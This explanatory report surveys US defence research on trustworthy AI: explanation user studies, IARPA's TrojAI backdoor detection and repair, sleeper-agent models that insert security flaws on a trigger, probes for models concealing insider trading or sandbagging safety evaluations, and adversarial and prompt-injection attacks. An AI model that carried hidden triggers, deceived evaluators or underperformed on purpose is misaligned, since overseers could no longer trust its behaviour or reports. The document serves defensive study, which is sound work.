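Other studies of the same kind of system had conflicting results. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), researchers at Georgia Tech, which belonged to Raytheon BBN's team, told people right after each guess whether the system had been right. Adding explanations to this feedback did not improve their guesses. A small neural network given only the probabilities the system assigned to its possible answers predicted success or failure with 81 percent accuracy, so those probabilities contained useful warning signs. In a later study by SRI and the University of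 California, San Diego, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), explanations did help people anticipate wrong answers. The benefit evidently depends on the kind of explanation and on what people already know.

Explanations can also raise trust without giving people a good reason for it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in an AI system. Many people apparently take any explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If DARPA had asked teams only to increase trust, rather than to make it appropriate, a team could have succeeded with random heatmaps.

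### An agent with nothing to explain

The Charles River Analytics team ran into a different problem. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly at the last moment. The team wanted to explain the agent's moves with counterfactuals, such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy hadn't been there".

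The explanations made no sense, and the team spent a long time looking for the fault in its own software. Then the researchers made small changes to the game, such as removing enemies, moving the player or marking part of the board as already visited. The agent's score collapsed every time, even when the change should have made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, without knowing what the character would do in another scene.

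This failed attempt at explanation was one of the program's more useful results. The agent had seemed competent judging by ordinary scores, and researchers discovered how unreliable it was only when they tried to explain its behavior. A convincing story about such an agent's intentions would also have been false, even if users liked it.

For its main user study, the team moved to the strategy game StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers had "poisoned" the helper to fail in about a third of the attacks. One version stopped shooting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players first defended the base alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after studying explanations of its past moves.

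Players' performance and understanding improved after they received the explanations, and the team found no significant improvement before then. Players learned when to switch the helper off, and some lured enemies away from places where it would fail. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the explanations came last. The planted failures also followed neat rules that an explanation could reveal, unlike the Amidar agent's failures.

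Even then, the players' theories about the helper made them misread or reject explanations. They had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and expected the helper to behave like a commercial game's AI. Some gave up on it after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. One thought the helper was "scared of the big enemies", and players credited it with elaborate tactics when it was just attacking whatever was nearest. To change these beliefs, the researchers had to guide people through contrasting examples and have them read explanations aloud. An analyst with a queue of alerts is unlikely to get that much coaching.

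### Can an explanation persuade without being true?

Petsiuk and colleagues objected to judging explanations by people's reactions. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. An accurate heatmap would highlight the grass, but people would rate it poorly because they expect it to highlight the cow. People can therefore rate an explanation highly because it resembles their own reasoning, even when the model works quite differently.

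Ray and colleagues showed that a map could score well for helpfulness without reflecting the system's reasoning. They had devised an automatic helpfulness score that closely tracked how well people could predict the system's success. They then used their error-predicting model to draw fake maps, highlighting the centre of the picture if it predicted a right answer and random places if it predicted a wrong one. The fake maps scored 14.5, while the best real attention map scored 3.9. Such maps could even be useful for warning users of likely errors, but a user who took them for explanations would have a false idea of how the system worked.

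One answer is to test faithfulness separately, without human judges. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted a picture's pixels in order of their supposed importance. If the map is accurate, the probability of the label should fall quickly. They also added pixels to a blurred picture, starting with the most important, and tracked the rise in probability. A weakness of these tests is that a half-deleted picture is unlike anything in the model's training. The classifier might label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon.

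Gunning's approach has a good defence too. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced another popular kind of heatmap, points out that a more faithful picture of a model might be so detailed that nobody could understand it. Somebody also has to choose among explanations that are all true. In an example Druce and colleagues borrow from philosophy, some flowers died because the gardener didn't water them, but they would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them. A useful explanation mentions only the gardener, but no automatic test of accuracy can select him over the Queen.

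Nourani and colleagues tested how false explanations affect people using an AI system. People answered 20 questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate, with help from a system that was right on 16 of them. Some saw only the system's answers, some also saw its real explanations, and some saw explanations that belonged to other questions. Those with the mismatched explanations performed worse than both other groups and agreed with the system less often, although its answers were the same. It is reassuring that people did not simply believe whatever they saw, but these explanations often pointed to the wrong part of the video, which made them easier to catch than a plausible false explanation, like the map that highlights the right truck.

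An explanation that people will rely on should therefore pass a test of faithfulness as well as a test with users. XAI's official measures required only user tests, although some of its researchers also tested faithfulness. None of the measures dealt with a system that might mislead its users to avoid correction. The managers and the evaluator probably saw little need for such a measure, since they wrote in 2021 that the "AI apocalypse" had faded to a distant curiosity.

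### What lasted

Kitware, a software company on Berkeley's team, built the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit, a free collection of the program's methods, in a one-year follow-on project. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the toolkit's move into a Pentagon program that develops software for testing AI across the Defense Department. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced another $2.2 million to continue this work. The funding shows that a Pentagon office considers the toolkit worth maintaining, but not how many testers use it.

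The toolkit now serves different people from the ones Gunning had in mind. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes heatmap software, including RISE, designed mainly for data scientists and other specialists. In one example, Hu and colleagues compared two models that detect objects in drone footage. Both found the same pedestrians, but one relied on heads and feet and the other on torsos. They also warn that saliency maps can mislead. Specialists have time to check a map against other evidence, so giving it to them is probably safer than giving it to an analyst as the reason for an alert.

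The program's methods and vocabulary have also lasted. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of ways to explain object detection, still includes RISE. The psychology team kept publishing until at least 2023, according to the list in Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 70 people to see an agent's explanations or not, and measured satisfaction, trust and whether people could identify the causes of its failures. These measures are close to Gunning's categories, but the researchers hoped for higher trust rather than "appropriate" trust, a distinction the experiments with random heatmaps showed to be important.

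XAI had less influence on later research into what happens inside models. A progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), featured "network dissection", a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for matching individual units in a neural network to concepts that people recognise. Researchers there also traced the most active path through a network to a given answer. Interpretability researchers have since asked similar questions about much larger models, and one XAI team applied its work to IARPA's TrojAI data on tampered models. But Gunning and Aha acknowledge that ways of linking concepts to parts of a network already existed when DARPA planned the program, so the program supported this research but did not start it.

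The toolkit's documentation for xaitk-saliency instead favours methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, because testers often can't inspect its internals. These methods can show which parts of an image affected the model's answer, but not what the model computed in between. The AI Forge program took up interpretability again in 2026, this time for frontier models.

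## What did IARPA's TrojAI program learn about hidden backdoors?

A backdoor, or Trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in an AI model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. *TrojAI*, IARPA's page about its program on the subject, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Such a model can pass every ordinary test because those tests don't include the trigger.

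Under TrojAI, which started work in 2020, IARPA paid teams to write software that estimates the chance that a model contains a backdoor. The best detectors did very well on models like those they were trained on, but often did worse on other kinds. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty.

### Why inspect the finished model?

An organisation worried about backdoors could check the training data, supervise the training or examine the finished model. IARPA chose to examine the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations buy models, download them or adapt one that somebody else trained. These organisations have the model but seldom see its original training data. Even a company that trains its own models can't check everything it collects from the web.

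This suited the intelligence agencies, but it made the problem harder because inspectors could not search the training data for suspicious examples. They had only the finished model's parameters, or weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training, and no list of triggers to try.

IARPA was also preparing for an attack that few people had seen outside a laboratory. TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors could have missed some attacks.

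Reese managed the program, and most of his co-authors built or tested its detectors, so their praise for it deserves some caution. Their accounts of what failed are more persuasive because they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

### How a round worked

The lead contractors were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, working with university groups. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The program applied the common task method, familiar from DARPA's speech research, to whole AI models:

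1. The testers produced a collection of models for one task, such as recognising traffic signs. About half contained backdoors.
2. They divided the models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. NIST released the training set, with the answers, to everyone.
3. Each team built a detector and packed it, with all the software it needed, into a single file called a container.
4. NIST ran the container on the secret test models, on a computer with no internet connection.
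5. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST scored the answers and posted the results on a public leaderboard.
6. Teams could improve their detectors and submit again about every 12 hours. NIST used the holdout models to check whether they were gradually tuning their software to the test set.

NIST withheld the test models from the teams because a researcher might have worked out some answers by hand, and IARPA wanted software that worked without its inventor present. This required a good deal of extra engineering, since research code often breaks when its author isn't there to fix it.

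Outsiders could enter too, though fewer took part than IARPA had hoped. The testers produced 19,264 models, from tiny networks that detect malicious software to language models with nine billion parameters. Teams had 1,000 image classifiers to learn from in June 2020, but only 12 models in the language model round of April 2024. The reduction was partly deliberate, since a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples.

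### Why NIST changed the score

NIST initially ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives the correct answer a probability of p, its penalty is −ln(p). Its score is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. A detector that answers 50 percent every time scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that, 0.345.

Suppose a detector is 99 percent sure about each of ten models and is right about nine. Its one mistake carries a penalty of 4.6, which brings its average penalty to 0.47, too high to meet the target. If its designers cap its confidence at 90 percent, the average falls to 0.33 and the detector passes, although it still makes the same mistake. Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned this trick and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities that they could have spent improving detection.

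NIST therefore made ROC-AUC, the area under the ROC curve, the main measure. As in DARPA's plans for CLARA, it shows how often a system ranks a positive case, here a backdoored model, above a negative one. Suppose a detector gives these probabilities:

| Models | Detector's scores |
|---|---|
| Three with backdoors | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Three clean | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |

The three backdoored models and three clean models form nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The detector ranks eight of these pairs correctly. In the other pair, it wrongly scores the backdoored model lower, at 0.4 against 0.5 for the clean one. Its ROC-AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Halving all six scores would not change the ROC-AUC, because it depends only on their order.

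A detector's results on the two measures could differ sharply. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times worse than answering 50 percent every time.

ROC-AUC also has a weakness, because it doesn't determine the score at which a buyer should reject a model. The right score depends on how common backdoors are. If a detector caught 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean ones, about nine in ten of its alarms would be correct in TrojAI's tests, where about half the models had backdoors. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct, even though the detector's ROC-AUC would be the same.

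### Looking for traces in the weights

The teams settled on two ways to find backdoors. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in the model's numerical weights without running the model. In a simple version from the University of California, San Diego, the software adds up the weights leading to each possible answer in an image classifier's last layer. A backdoor makes the model give one answer to almost any picture with the trigger, so the total for that answer tends to be unusually large. A standard statistical test then checks whether any total is an outlier.

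Other versions learn to detect backdoors from example models. The software reduces each example model to a list of numbers, such as the average and spread of the weights in every layer, and a second, much smaller model learns which lists come from backdoored models. Checking a new model is then quick.

The order of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same calculation and still have weights that look different. To make networks easier to compare, one team sorted the weights first. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits that had each been trained from random starting weights. It lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of traffic-scene classifier that developers had adapted from an existing model, because the units in adapted models were already lined up and sorting only removed useful information.

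Weight analysis works best on small models, when the detector has plenty of similar models to learn from. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor can be too faint to distinguish from normal variation. An attacker who knows the method can also try to keep the weights looking normal. A positive result is only a probability, so it provides no concrete evidence to show a supplier who denies tampering.

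### Reconstructing the trigger

The other approach, trigger inversion, tries to work out what the trigger is. For an image classifier, it goes roughly like this:

1. The software takes some clean pictures of one kind, such as stop signs, and picks a wrong answer, such as a speed limit.
2. It adds a small patch to the pictures and calculates which changes to the patch would make the wrong answer more likely.
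3. It makes those changes and repeats the calculation many times.
4. It does the same for other combinations of picture and wrong answer.
5. If one small patch turns nearly all the pictures into the same wrong answer, the model probably has a backdoor.

This method takes a lot of computing. For a classifier with 100 possible answers, the software has to try 9,900 combinations unless it can find a shortcut. Text is harder because words can't be adjusted a little at a time like the colour of a pixel. A vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments allows about 33 trillion possible triggers that are three fragments long. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same.

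Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. A comparison of ROC-AUC scores from five rounds shows that it wasn't always better:

| Round | Basic linear weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
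| Game-playing agent, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agent, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Different teams produced the two columns, so small differences between them mean little. But the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to near chance between two rounds of the same task, and a buyer could not have predicted that drop from the earlier result.

Investigators can also examine a reconstructed trigger, though they may not recognise it. For a 2024 competition, a TrojAI team used image-generating AI to make reconstructed triggers look more natural. The organisers then asked 100 people to identify each one from a list of eight options. While 92 percent identified a clownfish correctly, only 3 percent identified an apple, far fewer than would be expected from guessing. The team came second on average, so the task was hard for everyone.

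### Did the detectors learn about backdoors or about the test?

In the early image rounds, NIST checked whether detectors were overfitted to the training models and whether teams were using repeated submissions to learn the secret test answers. In February 2021, the first few promising detectors from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training set but poorly on the secret test. The team's next version did worse on the training set but better on the test, and beat the target. NIST found no sign that teams were exploiting repeated submissions, because they did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models.

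The other kind was building a detector that suited only one round. NIST took detectors from three image classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Many that did well on their own round did badly on the others, even though the task was the same. The Purdue and Rutgers team's later detectors did better on earlier rounds, which suggests that exposure to more kinds of model helped. Moving from images to language took substantial new work every time.

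Later analysis found that detectors worked fairly well across changes in a model's design or the source of its data, but were much more sensitive to training details, such as how long training lasted and how large each adjustment to the weights was. This is worrying because the testers chose those details, and a real attacker would choose others. Sealing the test models kept the teams from seeing the answers, but it couldn't ensure that the models resembled those of an unknown attacker.

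Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, much as IARPA's forecasting tournament benefited from participants who knew different things. The improvement was less reliable on the holdout models.

### False alarms and "natural" Trojans

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. Researchers at Johns Hopkins collected the clean models that at least half the teams had misclassified. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 percent of all clean models.

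One possible reason is that a model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans or natural vulnerabilities. They imagine a model that sorts satellite pictures and has learned to connect football pitches with schools. An opponent who discovered this could disguise a military base by building a pitch on it.

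The researchers tested this idea by searching traffic-sign classifiers for patches that worked like triggers. They sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. Apart from these, no small patch on a sign fooled a model more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Accidental weaknesses of this type therefore existed but were less effective. In some rounds, but not all, the misjudged models were also more likely to have had extra training to resist deliberate manipulation. That training may have made them look as if they had a backdoor, but the evidence is only a correlation.

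Another experiment looked for natural vulnerabilities in a model that classified satellite pictures. The model's error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The hour itself may not be the cause, because satellites may photograph some regions mostly at certain hours, and the analysis assumed that time of day was unrelated to location and other conditions.

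Natural Trojans may be the program's most useful discovery for AI safety. A search for sabotage can turn up a dangerous fault that nobody intended, and the developer needs to fix it either way. The program learned much less about such faults in language models. A study of "natural Trojans" in these models examined planted backdoors instead, as a first step.

### Can a backdoor be removed?

Throwing away an expensive model because it might contain a backdoor is wasteful, so in the program's last year IARPA added rounds on repairing models. The teams tried retraining them, deleting suspicious parts and blocking inputs that seemed to contain a trigger. NIST measured success with a score called fidelity:

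fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of normal ability kept

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 20 percent, it has removed 80 percent of that success. If the model also keeps 90 percent of its normal accuracy, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The attacker still succeeds one time in five despite this seemingly respectable score.

A method from SRI scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers, but language models were much harder to repair. The best of seven entries on a December 2024 leaderboard scored 0.52. Two of the entries left the models scoring about 25 percent or less on MMLU, which is no better than guessing on this general knowledge test with four options per question.

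NIST could calculate fidelity only because it knew the triggers. The owner of a suspicious model doesn't know them, and so can't measure how much of a backdoor is left. Repairing a clean model by mistake also makes it worse. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

### Language models and weaker backdoors

In the language model round of April 2024, four teams' best detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the test set had only 12 models and its backdoors were unusually reliable. To qualify, each trigger had to produce the planted behaviour more than 95 percent of the time.

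A backdoor that works only one time in five could still do harm if thousands of people use the model. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute therefore tested the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models whose backdoors had been too unreliable for the official test. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing.

With so few models, a couple of mistakes can change the score a lot, so this experiment shows that the perfect scores were fragile but not how fragile. Detectors held up better in an earlier round on question answering. The weaker backdoors in that round mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the official ones had to exceed 0.75, yet the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of ROC-AUC. Nobody has established why the two rounds differed.

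The triggers in the April 2024 round were also fixed sequences of words. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts such triggers with ones that look like ordinary context, such as the current year in a model's instructions. A search for one odd phrase could easily miss a trigger that looks ordinary.

Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI left largely unexplored. A few of its test models were slightly larger than that, but frontier models are far larger. The list also includes audio, reasoning models, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent's backdoor might be triggered by a situation, such as the absence of a human supervisor, which would leave trigger inversion with no patch or phrase to reconstruct. The harm might be an action taken many steps later. Reese and colleagues felt that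 TrojAI was "ending too soon", though they expected other programs at DARPA and IARPA to continue the work.

### Backdoors as a model of deception

While TrojAI was running, AI companies became interested in backdoors for a different reason. They worried that a model might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well in training and pursue a harmful goal later. Nobody had a confirmed example to study, so researchers planted hidden behaviour in models as a substitute.

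In the best-known experiment, published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers made "sleeper agent" models. One wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Reese and colleagues stress that standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and that training against known bad responses sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. A developer who saw such a model behave well could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

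That April, Anthropic showed that the sleeper agents were surprisingly easy to catch from the inside. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity:

1. They gave the model a question with two opposite answers, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" and with "no", and recorded the activity in one of its middle layers.
2. They subtracted one record from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers describing how the activity differed.
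3. They recorded the model's activity on new requests and measured how far it pointed in that direction.

Using only that one question, and no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, the probe separated requests that would set off the behaviour from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. The same method correctly found nothing in an ordinary model.

TrojAI researchers tried the idea on 40 language models. Their probes had a harder task in one respect, because the models varied in how they had learned the planted behaviour. The best probe for each backdoor averaged 0.998 when the model had been trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. This is probably because the probe reads the model's activity at a single moment, and that activity is less likely to reflect a response that may come much later.

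In another respect, the TrojAI test was easier, because the researchers trained each probe on examples of the trigger at work, which a buyer wouldn't have. Such a probe could be used to monitor for a known backdoor, but not to establish whether an unfamiliar model had one. Anthropic's probe is closer to what a buyer needs.

The TrojAI researchers borrowed a second tool from company laboratories, the sparse autoencoder, which is meant to split a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. They compared a clean model with one that had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully", and checked whether the word activated different features in the two models. It did in several layers, but so did the harmless word "talkative", so the researchers couldn't conclude that they had found the backdoor.

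It is harder to find examples of AI companies borrowing from TrojAI than of TrojAI borrowing from them. The program built its language model tests on models released by Meta and Google. TrojAI's own models and test results were also public, but Anthropic mentions no TrojAI work in its account of the research related to its probes, though one article is weak evidence about a whole industry.

Some recent work outside the program resembles trigger inversion. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, without knowing the triggers beforehand. With only 13 clean models, a detector with a false alarm rate as high as 20 percent could still raise none by luck. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors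 in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a different method on an openly available seven-billion-parameter model that replicates the sleeper agent experiment. The method found no phrase that set off the behaviour, but it did find phrases close to the trigger, which could help an investigator decide where to look.

Planted backdoors make good tests because researchers know which models have them, and both TrojAI's and Anthropic's scores depended on that knowledge. But planting may also make the behaviour easier to find. Anthropic's researchers found that the difference between safe and unsafe requests dominated the activity in their models' middle layers, and they suspected that their own training had caused this. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A model that had developed a hidden goal by itself might not have such an obvious signal.

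*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes a test closer to that danger. The researchers trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then applied them to a 70-billion-parameter model as it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. TrojAI never ran a comparable test. Its detectors looked for behaviour an attacker might plant, and its testers could score the detectors' answers only because they had planted that behaviour themselves.

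## How did DARPA define robustness and assurance for learning systems?

Between 2018 and 2026, DARPA ran at least six programs meant to make learning systems dependable. It defined failure differently in each, so a system could pass one program's test and fail another's.

DARPA's *AI Next* describes an investment of more than $2 billion, announced in September 2018, in some 50 new and existing programs. Mobility Engineering Technology's *DARPA Invests Big in Its AI Portfolio* counted only "over 20" programs. Because the $2 billion covers existing programs too, it doesn't show how much of the money was new. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* acknowledged that the ways AI fails were poorly understood, and that changes too slight to fool a person could easily fool machine learning.

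AI Forward followed in 2023, with two workshops for about 200 people. It focuses on theory, engineering, and cooperation between people and AI, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. By 2023, roughly 70 percent of the agency's programs used AI in some way, and more than 30 were about AI techniques themselves. The president requested another $310 million for AI Forward in the 2025 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

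The word "robustness" had two meanings. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as steady performance when the task or the surroundings change, excluding changes made by an opponent. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), one of the programs the paper lists, dealt only with opponents and excluded resistance to ordinary noise.

| Program | What the system must cope with | What counts as success |
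|---|---|---|
| GARD | Someone tampering with its inputs or training data | A defence restores the accuracy that an attack took away |
| Assured Autonomy | Conditions that its designers did not test | Continuing evidence that a vehicle is safe |
| SAIL-ON | New kinds of event | The system notices, describes and adapts to them |
| Competency-Aware Machine Learning | Its own weak spots | The system knows when it will do badly |
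| AI Quantified (AIQ) | Questions that nobody has tested it on | Researchers predict its score to within 5 percent |
| SABER | An enemy in realistic field conditions | A simulated enemy finds better ways to degrade it |

### GARD and the attacker who adapts

As an example of the problem, Matt Turek, who had managed DARPA's explainable AI program, said that a specially designed sticker might make a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out four years of research on defences for images, sound and video. It covered attackers who know everything about a model, attackers who can only send it inputs and watch the outputs, and attackers who can do neither. Some tests had to take place in the physical world, because a defence that cleans up digital files may not work against a sticker.

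GARD's two main measures compare four accuracy figures: the model's normal accuracy (N), and its accuracy under attack with no defence (P), with an existing defence (B) and with the new defence (M).

share of lost accuracy restored = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a classifier normally labels 90 percent of pictures correctly, but an attack cuts this to 10 percent. An existing defence raises accuracy to 34 percent, and a new one raises it to 70 percent. The new defence has restored 60 of the 80 lost points, or 0.75 of the loss, and its gain is 60/24 = 2.5 times that of the old one. That would meet the second phase's targets for images, which were 0.7 and 2. The final targets were 0.95 and 3.

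For sound and video the final targets were 0.95 and 100. Even a perfect defence can be 100 times better than the existing one only if the existing one restores at most 1 percent of the lost accuracy. DARPA was therefore assuming that existing defences for sound and video were nearly useless, and any real progress on them outside the program would have made its target impossible to reach. In its solicitation, DARPA also wanted the targets to fall "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples. Read literally, this lets a defence pass on its best tenth of samples, although DARPA may have meant that nine samples in ten should reach the target. Either reading allows a defence to fail on the worst samples, which a real attacker would look for.

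The existing defence that DARPA had in mind was adversarial training. Instead of training a model only on ordinary pictures, developers look for the small change to each picture that hurts the model most, and train it to answer correctly anyway:

minimise the average of [the largest loss from any change no bigger than ε]

This works against any method of attack that keeps the change within the size limit ε. But training is slow, and somebody has to choose how to measure the size of a change. A limit on how much each pixel may change offers little protection against a sticker that changes a few pixels completely.

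Most other defences had a worse problem. Their inventors had tested them against attacks designed for something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works. It also recommends scoring a defence against the best attack for each picture. If two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 pictures, the model appears to be 50 percent accurate against either. But if they fool it on different halves, an attacker who can choose between them will succeed every time.

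*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published defences. The researchers read each paper for reasons the defence might still fail, then designed attacks based on those reasons. Several defences failed in similar ways, even though the original papers had tested them. The researchers concluded that nobody should believe a claim of robustness without a strong adaptive test, but they did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences were worthless.

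GARD's response was to make testing easier. DARPA (2021) released a public platform called Armory, which works roughly like this:

1. A researcher supplies a model and its defence, and picks a scenario, such as detecting objects in street scenes.
2. Armory takes known attacks from a software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and runs them against the model.
3. It measures performance with and without the attack.
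4. The researcher changes the scenario or the attack and runs the test again, to see whether the defence still holds.

A dataset from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, helped researchers reproduce attacks that use physical patches. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences it knew were broken and that imitated common ideas, so that researchers could practise finding the flaws. This practice was useful because the usual mistake was to believe a defence was general when a slight variation in the attack would defeat it.

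But the program's rules limited how far it could test adaptation. Evaluators used published attacks, which they could adjust to fit a scenario, and the solicitation barred research teams from inventing new ones. This ban presumably kept DARPA from funding new ways to attack its own side's systems. It also meant that a new defence could score well because nobody had yet published the attack that would break it.

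Turek said in 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gave no scores, and DARPA's *GARD* lists software and data rather than results against the targets. The program's second manager, Bruce Draper, had already given up on the guarantee in its name. He said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that he didn't expect any one defence to be perfect forever. He hoped developers would share common tools, so that a new defence could spread quickly after each new attack. Ordinary computer security works this way, and this is probably the more realistic goal, but it leaves users exposed between the attack and the update.

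GARD's assumptions hold less well for language models. People agree on what a picture of a tank shows, and limiting the size of an attacker's changes can keep the tank recognisable. A request to a language model may have many acceptable answers, and changing one word can legitimately change which answers are acceptable. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for its user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers this danger in Google's models, criticises many academic tests for still relying on attacks that don't adapt, a mistake that researchers working on image classifiers had been warned about seven years earlier.

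### Assured Autonomy and the taxiing aircraft

The Assured Autonomy program covered vehicles that steer with learned components, and it assumed that no one was attacking them. Engineers normally collect evidence that a vehicle is safe before anyone uses it. That isn't enough when a component has learned its behaviour from examples, because the vehicle will meet conditions the examples did not cover. The program's goal was therefore to keep collecting evidence while the vehicle was running.

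A taxiing aircraft shows what this involves. Suppose it uses a camera to follow the line down the middle of a taxiway:

1. The camera photographs the ground ahead several times a second.
2. A neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing.
3. A conventional controller uses the estimate to steer. Engineers can analyse this part with methods they already trust.
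4. A separate program, the runtime monitor, checks whether to believe the network. It might ask whether the picture resembles those used in training, or whether the aircraft could really have moved three metres sideways since the last one.
5. If the check fails, the aircraft brakes or alerts a pilot.

The assurance argument connects these parts to a claim that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway. Suppose the wheels have four metres of spare pavement on each side and the network was never wrong by more than one metre in testing, which leaves three metres. If the network then fails in unfamiliar light and the aircraft veers off by about six degrees at five metres a second, it drifts half a metre sideways each second. Braking at one metre per second squared takes five seconds, during which the aircraft drifts another 1.25 metres. The monitor therefore has (3 − 1.25) / 0.5 = 3.5 seconds to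 detect the problem.

An inspector can now question each step, such as whether the tests included wet tarmac and whether the brakes are as good in rain as claimed. The hardest question is whether the monitor might fail at the same moment as the network. A low sun could mislead both, especially if developers trained both on pictures taken at midday. Records from everyday use help here, because a rise in alarms, or a drift that set off no alarm, shows that part of the argument is wrong. The aircraft should then stop taxiing by itself until engineers have fixed that part.

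There is less evidence of what the program achieved. DARPA (2018) included it in an overview of its AI strategy. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) counted it among the defence agencies' successes in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, but they offered no test results and work for the defence and intelligence organisations that stood to benefit.

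The approach relies on a physical quantity to check, which is the taxiing aircraft's distance from the line, and a safe response if the check fails, which is to stop. A language model usually lacks both. A monitor can't measure the accuracy of a legal summary the way it measures distance, and stopping a model halfway through changing a hospital's records can do harm. The method fits a language model best when the model does a narrow job whose results other software can verify.

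### Novelty and knowing one's limits

Engineers can build a monitor for unfamiliar lighting because they know that lighting varies. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) studied how a system should respond to changes nobody had anticipated. Jensen and colleagues describe its aim as finding the scientific principles a system needs to detect, characterise and adapt to novelty.

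A system can detect that something is new and still handle it badly. For example, a delivery robot's wheels might begin to slip on an unfamiliar kind of flooring. The robot detects the change by noticing that its movements no longer match its predictions. It characterises the change by working out that the floor, not a motor, is the cause. It then adapts by slowing down on that floor, and does better the next time. A robot that detects the change without characterising it may drive its wheels harder instead.

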